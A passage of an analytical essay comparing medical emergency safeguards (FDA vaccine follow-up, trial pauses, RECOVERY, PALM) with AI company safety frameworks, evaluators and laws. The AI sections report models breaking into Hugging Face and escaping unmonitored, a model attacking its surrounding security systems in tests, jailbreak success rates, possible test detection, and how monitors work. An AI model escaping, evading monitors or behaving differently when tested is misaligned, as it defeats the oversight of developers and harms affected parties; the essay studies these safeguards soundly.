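The FDA sent its draft to the health department and the White House in September. Hahn recalled that Mark Meadows, President Trump's chief of staff, and other officials objected to the 60 days and suggested changes. Hahn refused, partly because he expected any change to reach the newspapers and reduce confidence in the vaccines. On September 23 Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve. Six days later Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine center, wrote to Hahn that the uncertainty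 was causing more problems than a decision either way would.

The FDA then found another way to publish. It was preparing papers for an October 22 meeting of its vaccine advisory committee, a group of outside experts. An appendix summarized the advice the agency had already given manufacturers, including the two months. On October 6 the FDA put the papers online. Hahn told the White House beforehand but did not ask permission. Later that day Meadows called to say that the White House had cleared the formal guidance.

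Much of this account comes from Hahn, who had reason to present himself as firm, and the subcommittee's Democratic majority had reason to publicize interference by Trump. Two anonymous officials told reporters at the time that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review. But messages from September show FDA staff waiting for an approval that did not come, and Trump attacked the guidance in public. White House officials also had a substantive objection, that the two months could unreasonably delay the vaccines (Associated Press, 2020).

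Nine vaccine makers had made an early authorization harder on September 8 by pledging to wait for proof from phase 3 trials. The pledge did not mention two months of follow-up, and it left each company to judge when it had enough evidence. But a company that applied early would have broken a promise its competitors were keeping. The government had requested the hydroxychloroquine authorization itself, but it would have needed a company's data to authorize a new vaccine.

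The two-month standard seems to have held because everybody knew the number, so nobody could lower it quietly. The law did little to protect it. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) describes the guidance as nonbinding, and the FDA answers to the health secretary. Hahn later said that the country should seriously consider making the agency independent, because its superiors could reverse its scientific decisions.

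Pressure resumed in December. On the 11th, with Pfizer's application under review, Meadows told Hahn to authorize the vaccine as quickly as possible and made a remark that Hahn thought might be about his job. The FDA authorized it that day. By then the advisory committee had met, the two months of follow-up were complete, and Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that the agency would go ahead, so the call may have sped up the paperwork but did not reduce the evidence behind the decision.

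### The cost of waiting two months

Richard Chappell's argument about vaccine regulators also applies to this standard, since people were dying every day that Americans went without a vaccine. Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked, and applied for authorization on November 20, when it had enough follow-up data. Judging by those dates, the requirement delayed the application by 11 days.

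The true figure could be higher. Pfizer had planned to check its results after 32 cases of COVID-19. According to the medical news site STAT, the company dropped that check after discussions with the FDA and left volunteers' samples untested until November 4. When it tested them, it found 94 cases. A check at 32 cases might have given an answer in late October, about four weeks before the application.

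A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose an earlier authorization would have protected a million nursing home residents 11 days sooner, that 3 in 1,000 of them were dying of COVID-19 each week, and that the vaccine would have prevented 80% of those deaths. The delay then cost

1,000,000 × 0.003 × (11/7) × 0.80 ≈ 3,800 lives.

The figure for a four-week delay is 9,600. These inputs are assumptions, but they are not far from conditions in American nursing homes that winter, so the objection is serious.

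The two months did not uncover a dangerous side effect in either of the first two vaccines. The main benefit of waiting was probably public trust. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would take a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, then rose to 60% in November. Nobody can say how much of the recovery came from the FDA's standard, because Pfizer and Moderna had also announced good results by the end of the November survey. But even a small loss of trust could have been deadly. If an authorization that looked political had led 1% of the roughly 55 million Americans aged 65 or older to refuse the vaccine, and 1% of those who refused had died as a result, 5,500 people would have died, more than from an 11-day delay. If 2% had refused, the deaths would have exceeded those from a four-week delay.

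The FDA could also have saved time without changing the standard. Its review of Pfizer's application took 21 days. Britain's regulator, which had been examining the data as they arrived, authorized the same vaccine on December 2, nine days before the FDA.

For nursing home residents, though, the objection is hard to answer. On the same assumptions, the 11-day wait gave each of them about a 1 in 265 chance of a death that the vaccine would have prevented. It's difficult to imagine a side effect that dangerous showing up only in the last 11 days of follow-up. A single standard for everyone was easier to explain and defend, but it was too slow for the people in the most danger. The FDA could have defended an earlier authorization for nursing home residents alone, although the trials had included few people so frail.

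### Stopping a trial for one illness

In September and October 2020, two companies stopped giving doses in trials with tens of thousands of volunteers because one person in each had fallen ill.

AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide on September 6, after a British volunteer developed symptoms of spinal cord inflammation. Independent experts reviewed the case, and the British trial resumed on September 12 with the regulator's agreement. The FDA did not let the American trial resume until October 23, nearly seven weeks after the pause. Johnson & Johnson announced a pause on October 12. Its data monitoring committee found no clear cause for the illness that had prompted the pause and recommended continuing. The FDA agreed, and the company announced the restart on October 23, after 11 days.

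Three parties therefore had some power over each trial. The company could immediately stop giving doses, the monitoring committee could see which volunteers had received the vaccine, and the regulator could keep the trial closed. The committee's role matters because the volunteers, their doctors and the company's team are not supposed to know who received the vaccine. If the company checked every time a volunteer fell ill, it would gradually spoil its own experiment.

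A single illness during a vaccine trial seldom proves that the vaccine caused it. Suppose researchers follow 20,000 vaccinated people for two months, and that 100 rare illnesses each strike one person in 100,000 a year. Any particular one has about a 3% chance of appearing, but on average about three of the hundred will appear even if the vaccine is harmless. A committee that ended trials at the first rare illness would end nearly all of them, so a short pause to investigate makes more sense.

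The Johnson & Johnson case shows the limits of such an investigation. The volunteer, a 25-year-old man who had received the vaccine, had a clot in the veins that drain the brain, with bleeding. This was probably an early case of the clotting that led American officials to pause use of the vaccine in April 2021. The committee was still right to restart the trial, because one case could not have shown a pattern. But because the trial had been paused, doctors had already studied his case closely when others appeared.

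Pausing was expensive for AstraZeneca. By the time results from its American trial came out in March 2021, the FDA had authorized three other vaccines, and it never authorized AstraZeneca's. The pause was only one reason for this, but a company that foresaw such a loss would have a motive to explain away a participant's illness.

AstraZeneca's monitoring committee later showed its independence again. When the company announced in March 2021 that its vaccine was 79% effective, the committee warned American health officials that the figure might rest on outdated data, and the officials made the warning public within a day. Two days later AstraZeneca issued a corrected figure of 76%, a small difference that outsiders would not have known to ask about.

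### RECOVERY

In Britain, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford wrote the first draft of the RECOVERY trial's protocol on March 10, 2020, and enrolled the first patient nine days later. The trial still had ethical approval, consent and random assignment.

Horby and Landray saved time by asking little of busy hospitals. Any hospital patient with COVID-19 could join if the doctor saw no reason against it. A website randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. Staff filled in one short form at the start and another when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days, and national health records supplied much of the rest. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. Patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. This would be a serious flaw in a trial that measured how people felt, but it matters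 much less in one that counts deaths.

Britain's chief medical officers also wrote to hospitals asking them to enroll patients in trials. They wrote that treating a patient outside an available trial was "a wasted opportunity to create information that will benefit others." The American convalescent plasma program, by contrast, had no control group.

| Patients in RECOVERY | Usual care: number and share who died | With the drug: number and share who died |
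|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone, all patients | 4,321; 25.7% | 2,104; 22.9% |
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 683; 41.4% | 324; 29.3% |
| Dexamethasone, on oxygen only | 2,604; 26.2% | 1,279; 23.3% |
| Dexamethasone, no oxygen | 1,034; 14.0% | 501; 17.8% |
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 3,155; 25.0% | 1,561; 27.0% |

Dexamethasone saved about one life for every eight ventilated patients treated. Among patients who needed no oxygen, more died with the drug than without it, though that difference could be due to chance. On June 16, the team announced the dexamethasone result, 98 days after the first draft of the protocol.

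RECOVERY's monitoring committee also helped the trial avoid stopping over a false alarm. When the Surgisphere study led WHO to pause its hydroxychloroquine trial in May, RECOVERY's committee examined the deaths among the trial's own patients and saw no reason to stop. The committee looked again on June 4 at the British regulator's request and advised the investigators to look at the results too. The investigators stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine the next day because they had enough evidence that it did not help.

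Good evidence also made it easier to resist pressure. After the FDA revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine, Steven Hatfill, a volunteer adviser at the White House, drafted a request to restore it, which a Michigan hospital group submitted on July 6. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that Peter Navarro, a senior White House adviser, put inappropriate pressure on him to agree. The FDA refused in August. Officials had accepted a weak study in March, but by then they could cite a randomized comparison of more than 4,700 patients.

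### Randomizing in a conflict zone

Britain was at peace and had a national health service. The PALM trial of Ebola treatments, by contrast, took place in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups were fighting and many people distrusted health workers. Congo declared the outbreak on August 1, 2018, and the first patient joined the trial on November 20. In February 2019 attackers set fire to treatment centers in Katwa and Butembo, two of the trial's sites, but the trial continued.

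Sabue Mulangu and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019.

| Treatment | Patients | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 169 | 84 (50%) |
| Remdesivir | 175 | 93 (53%) |
| MAb114 | 174 | 61 (35%) |
| REGN-EB3 | 155 | 52 (34%) |

The researchers added REGN-EB3 after the trial had begun, so they compared it only with the 154 ZMapp patients who enrolled during the same period, of whom 51% died.

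On August 9, 2019, the monitoring committee reviewed data on 499 patients. REGN-EB3 had passed a statistical boundary the researchers had set beforehand, and MAb114 was doing about as well. The committee recommended assigning no more patients to ZMapp or remdesivir, and from then on patients received one of the two better drugs.

PALM addressed much of the objection doctors had raised during the West African epidemic, because every patient received an experimental drug as well as ordinary care. But this meant the trial could not show whether ZMapp or remdesivir was better than ordinary care alone. In both PALM and the favipiravir study in Guinea, a patient's chance of survival depended heavily on how much virus was in the blood. This had prevented the Guinea study from showing whether favipiravir worked. PALM assigned patients to drugs at random, so those with a lot of virus were about equally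 likely to end up in each group.

### Protocols written before the outbreak

The PALM trial took 16 weeks to enroll its first patient. Uganda did much worse in 2022, when it had an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the more common Ebola virus. Sudan virus had no approved vaccine, and experimental doses arrived after 79 days, when there were no new cases whose contacts could be vaccinated.

Researchers kept the protocol and the doses. When Uganda declared another outbreak of the same virus on January 30, 2025, they began vaccinating people on February 3. They used ring vaccination, which means offering the vaccine to people who have been near each patient and to the people near them.

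The trial could show that a team can start within four days, and it could collect information on safety and immune responses. But the outbreak ended in April with only 14 confirmed and probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. With no more than a handful of infections after vaccination starts, a useless vaccine and an excellent one can produce the same result. In a 2015 ring trial in Guinea, by contrast, nobody vaccinated in the rings assigned to immediate vaccination fell ill from the tenth day on, while 16 people did in the rings that had to wait.

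A much larger test began on May 15, 2026, when Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another relative of Ebola. The virus had no approved treatment or vaccine. By the end of November it had infected more than 12,200 people and killed over 6,000, according to Channel Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment, prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026).

Researchers finalized the core protocol for PARTNERS, a treatment trial, in February 2024, before anyone knew which virus it would be used for. They first used it that September, during a Marburg virus outbreak in Rwanda, and were enrolling patients within three weeks of the outbreak's declaration, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026). For the 2026 Ebola outbreak, they had to add annexes for the new virus and for each country. The first patient joined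 on July 2, seven weeks after the declaration. The University of Oxford's *100th patient enrolled in PARTNERS trial to identify the first effective treatments* (2026) calls it the fastest randomized trial of Ebola treatments ever. Seven weeks was still a long time, because the virus had killed 438 people by July 2.

| Outbreak | Trial | What was ready | Time from declaration to first participant |
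|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 2018 | PALM | Drugs already in use outside a trial | 16 weeks |
| Uganda, 2022 | Ring vaccination | No doses in the country | Never started |
| Rwanda, 2024 | PARTNERS | Core protocol | Under 3 weeks |
| Uganda, 2025 | Ring vaccination | Protocol and doses | 4 days |
| Congo, 2026 | PARTNERS | Core protocol and candidate drugs | 7 weeks |
| Congo, 2026 | Tumaini (vaccines) | No vaccine tested in people against this virus | 23 weeks |

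PARTNERS randomizes each patient twice, once for an antibody treatment called MBP134 and once for remdesivir. A quarter of the patients get both drugs, a quarter get only MBP134, a quarter get only remdesivir, and a quarter get neither. With 1,000 patients, the researchers can compare 500 who received MBP134 with 500 who did not, and do the same for remdesivir. If they instead compared each drug alone with ordinary care, each comparison would have only 250 patients on either side. For a drug that cuts deaths from 25% to 17%, the larger comparison has about an 88% chance of detecting the benefit, and the smaller one about 60%. The method works best if neither drug changes how well the other works.

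More than 1,000 patients had joined by November 30, and independent monitors were preparing to decide whether the results were clear enough to release before Christmas. In early figures, 21% of participants had died, compared with about 50% of patients across the outbreak. That gap does not show that either drug works, because about a quarter of the participants received neither drug, and everyone in the trial had reached a treatment center alive and received good care.

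The low death rate also helped the trial. Placide Mbala, who co-led it, said rumors about "guinea pigs" eased when residents saw fewer coffins leaving the centers.

The vaccine trial, Tumaini, started much later, on October 23. No vaccine against Bundibugyo virus had been through even the first small trials, and a prepared protocol is of little use without a vaccine to test. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) reports that Tumaini began with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against the more common Ebola virus, and that researchers planned to add two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo. In the meantime, WHO's vaccine advisers advised against using Ervebo outside research, even for people at risk, because the evidence that it protects against Bundibugyo was limited and inconclusive. If Ervebo works, people died because of the wait, but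 giving them an ineffective vaccine might have led them to take more risks around the sick.

### What the safeguards had in common

These safeguards shared five features to varying degrees. They were set in advance, often relied on a number, were controlled by people who would not gain from a favorable result, were visible to outsiders, and were usually fast enough not to be the main cause of delay. The table also includes a safeguard that failed, the objections of scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to authorizing convalescent plasma in August 2020.

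| Safeguard | Set in advance | Numerical | Independent | Public | Fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine follow-up | Yes | Yes | Partly: the FDA sells nothing but answers to the health secretary | From October 6 | Mostly |
| Trial pauses | Yes | No: experts judged each illness | Yes | Yes, within days | Yes, except AstraZeneca's in the US |
| RECOVERY | Yes | Partly: its committee judged when the evidence was strong enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
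| PALM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow to start |
| NIH objections to plasma (failed) | No | No | Partly: also government scientists | Only through the press | Yes |

The plasma case involved the same commissioner and White House as the dispute over vaccines, and came only weeks earlier. NIH officials said the data were too weak to show that plasma worked, and their objections delayed the authorization. Francis Collins, NIH's director, told Hahn that Trump was dismayed by the delay. Trump then accused the FDA of stalling. Hahn called Trump on August 22, and the FDA authorized plasma the next day.

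The NIH scientists had expertise and a good argument, but no one had specified in advance how much evidence plasma would need, so Hahn could authorize it without breaking a published rule. To loosen the standard for vaccines in September, he would have had to publicly shorten the two-month follow-up requirement.

There are other explanations for the difference. A stricter standard made sense for vaccines because they were for healthy people, while plasma was for people already in hospital. The vaccine makers also supported the FDA. Hahn's overstatement of plasma's benefit, which had embarrassed the agency, may also have helped the vaccine safeguard hold. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* describes the vaccine guidance as partly an attempt to restore confidence after such missteps.

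Some of these features matter more than others. The trial pauses worked without a numerical threshold because experts with access to the data could judge each case. Independence and publicity seem harder to do without. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote its 1947 consent rules before the last plutonium injection, but secrecy kept outsiders from objecting when researchers broke one of them. These are also only a few cases, and people are more likely to remember a safeguard if it held.

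A principle alone is weaker than any of the successful safeguards. The World Medical Association revised its Declaration of Helsinki in October 2024 and added a passage on public health emergencies, which says "it remains essential to uphold the ethical principles in this Declaration." Under the revised text, doctors who give patients unproven treatments should also avoid compromising clinical trials. Many doctors who prescribed hydroxychloroquine and plasma in 2020 did not manage this. The Declaration is public and written in advance, but it contains no thresholds, and the association cannot stop a trial. It relies on ethics committees, regulators and journals to apply it, and they come under pressure in an emergency.

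## Safeguards in AI companies, compared

Unlike the Declaration of Helsinki, AI companies' frontier safety frameworks contain thresholds, and a company can stop its own work when a model crosses one. Their weakness is that usually nobody else can make the company stop. The strongest evidence that such a rule can still bind a company is that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026.

### How OpenAI slowed Astra

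Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

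On the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

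OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers had to show that flying was unsafe. If OpenAI had waited until it firmly classified Astra as Critical, on September 1, work on Astra could have continued for another 25 days without the new controls.

On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

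OpenAI had also built a new monitoring system, in which simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under the new rule, staff would have needed a firm reason to let the Hugging Face test continue in June, as they did.

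Monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. On the same machines, a ten-day job spent entirely on running a model would take twelve days with monitoring. OpenAI required the system for training and tests in which its most capable models use tools.

In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's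 account.

OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people working on defense. Monitors would stop the public version if it seemed to be doing something unauthorized. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitors might also interrupt legitimate work.

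The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also relies on filters and on tracking suspicious accounts. In another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, unless Astra detected that it was being tested.

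### The rule and the break-in

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down, one of which was that its models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier. Its posts make it possible to partly separate the two reasons.

| Measure | When | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Stop running leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the break-in | The break-in |
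| Pause reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The break-in |
| Pause Astra work that lacked stricter security | From August 7 | The framework |
| Monitor every use of Astra with tools | From August 7 | The framework |
| Hold back the largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Both |
| Limit access to Astra's hacking abilities | At release | The framework |

The break-in seems to explain the broadest pause. But Astra was not involved in the break-in, which therefore gave OpenAI little reason to treat Astra more strictly than Sol. The stricter treatment began the day after the company decided that Astra might be Critical, which is good evidence that the rule had an effect separate from the break-in's. OpenAI also shelved a planned Astra launch around the start of October after a failed safety test, more than two months after the break-in became public.

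The break-in probably made the rule easier to obey, because engineers were already rebuilding the research systems and journalists were watching the company closely. The break-in had also exposed a gap in monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A better test of the rule would be a model that reached the Critical level when there had been no recent breach and a competitor was about to release something more capable.

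The framework was also less specific than the FDA's 2020 vaccine standard, which set a number of months. OpenAI's threshold was defined by what a model could do, but the company worked out many of the detailed security requirements only after it had evidence about Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. No outside body had to agree before the company restarted its largest run on August 28.

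A month after that restart, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any such run continues. It offered first guidelines for these documents and said it was working on a framework to formalize the practice. The large run may have had some documentation of its own, but outsiders did not yet have a published standard to compare it with.

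OpenAI had announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of it dated from December 2023, when the company was thinking mainly about the danger of releasing a model, so there were good reasons to extend it to training. The changes announced since then have mostly added requirements. Still, a company that rewrites a rule while it is delaying the company's most valuable product could easily weaken it. Outsiders could guard against this by comparing the old and new texts and checking whether the new one would have required every pause that OpenAI made in August.

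OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. That figure is easy to test, but it doesn't include the time before a person or monitor gives the instruction.

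In November 2026, Anthropic also postponed its next release by six weeks, and it had earlier delayed training a model to improve security. But it had already dropped its general promise to pause, so its leaders seem to have chosen these delays rather than followed a fixed rule. The delays are welcome, but they give less assurance than a rule would that Anthropic will do the same next time. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a comparable delay.

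### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside groups used to test a model shortly before its release, if they tested it at all. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the finished model also learns little about whether the company's monitors work or how staff respond to a warning.

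In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's first partner was METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

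METR soon disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a fuller, private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

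OpenAI and Anthropic therefore handled uncertainty near a threshold differently. OpenAI treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule out that it was, whereas Anthropic reported a figure of nearly two as less than two. The consequences of reaching a threshold also differed. Williams and Freund explain that at its threshold for automated research, Anthropic promises only to pursue the relevant goals in a public list of safety plans, which it calls "no hard commitments." The public therefore learned more about how close Anthropic was to the threshold, but Anthropic would not have had to stop anything if it had reported crossing it.

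METR's work was limited mainly by what it could publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR published its findings a week after the work ended. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This is a real safety concern, since a report on how AI speeds up research could help others do the same. But a company would also want to hide such information for commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

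OpenAI named its four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16.

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will probably test its monitors as well.
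- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than an independent check (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's program overall because nobody forced the company to start it, but says it falls short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

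*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests to see more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so some people outside the company's day-to-day management will see them.

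Apollo's rules on conversations with staff matter most for detecting when OpenAI is rushing. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a test to meet a launch date, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but a decision to rush may leave few records, and staff may be the only people who know why a test was short. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who says the reason was how he communicated with METR, so a worried employee might well decide to say nothing.

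Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The first point is fair, since the FDA and the companies it regulates had decades to work out how to monitor drug trials, and these arrangements are a few months old.

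| | Data monitoring committee | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Trial results as they arrive, including who received which treatment | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Selected models, records and tests |
| What it can publish | Little during the trial, though it can warn officials | Its conclusions, with redactions | Its conclusions, with redactions; Transluce only on released models |
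| What happens after a bad result | It recommends stopping, often under a boundary fixed beforehand | It can report the problem | They can report the problem; Transluce can also take disputes to a board committee |
| Who can enforce a stop | The company, an ethics committee or a regulator | The company | The company |

A data monitoring committee cannot usually stop a trial by itself either. Its recommendation matters because everyone has agreed beforehand what kind of result should end the trial, and because a regulator can keep the trial closed if the company ignores the committee. METR and Apollo are in some ways more open than such a committee, since they publish during the work and tell readers about restrictions. But nobody has publicly specified a finding that would automatically pause a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements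 "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that the company rushed a review, because attackers could not exploit that.

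### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require the companies to do some of what they had promised voluntarily. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares all three.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
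| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it | Write one before putting a model on the market |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two days for serious damage to critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the gravest risks | No special protection, but general state labor law applies | EU whistleblower law applies |
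| Emergency exception for developers | None | None | None for general-purpose models |

The code of practice is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show another way that it meets the Act's binding duties.

California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own published framework. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, that maximum would be $900 million, so only the European penalty seems large enough to outweigh the value of an early launch.

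SB 53 has no emergency exception, but a company can loosen its safety rules without one. The company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company that decided a competitor was too close could weaken a safeguard at once and explain why up to 30 days later. It would at least have to give its reason in writing, and the law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. A stricter law could require the explanation before the change took effect.

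Companies can also keep their stronger promises outside their legal compliance documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with California's law and the European code. Its Preparedness Framework remains separate and covers practices that go beyond the law. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. This separation makes it unclear whether a regulator could have acted if OpenAI had ignored the rule that slowed Astra. A company might reasonably promise more in a voluntary document than in a legal one, but it can also withdraw the extra promises more easily.

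The reporting rules cover a narrow set of incidents. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers may not count if nobody is hurt. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the company reports them to officials, who decide whether to tell anyone else. Neither SB 53 nor the code sets a deadline for telling a victim such as Services Australia, which waited weeks to hear about the Medicare breach.

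SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection does not extend to a software engineer who notices a problem, and the law does not list outside evaluators among the people whom staff may tell. An employee in Korbak's position might therefore have to rely on other laws, even if what he told METR was true and important.

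European whistleblower law covers more people, including contractors, and has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. People must generally report to the company or an authority before going public, but they can go public directly if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as an emergency. In this case, an emergency loosens secrecy rules rather than safety rules. The law may do little to protect staff in San Francisco, where most of the relevant decisions are made.

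The AI Act does contain emergency exceptions elsewhere. A national authority can temporarily allow the use of a particular "high-risk" AI system while the usual assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In an urgent case, police can start using live facial recognition before a court or an independent authority has approved it, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If they do not get it, they must stop and delete the data. These exceptions resemble declared emergencies because each has a limited scope and someone outside the organization that wants the exception can end it. An AI company could copy the second one for its own reviews by having an outside evaluator decide within a day whether a rushed step was justified.

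### Emergency planning in China

The Chinese government already treats AI as a possible source of national emergencies, but so far it has mainly used this idea to call for more preparation. The national emergency plan it released in February 2025 lists AI security risks alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI.

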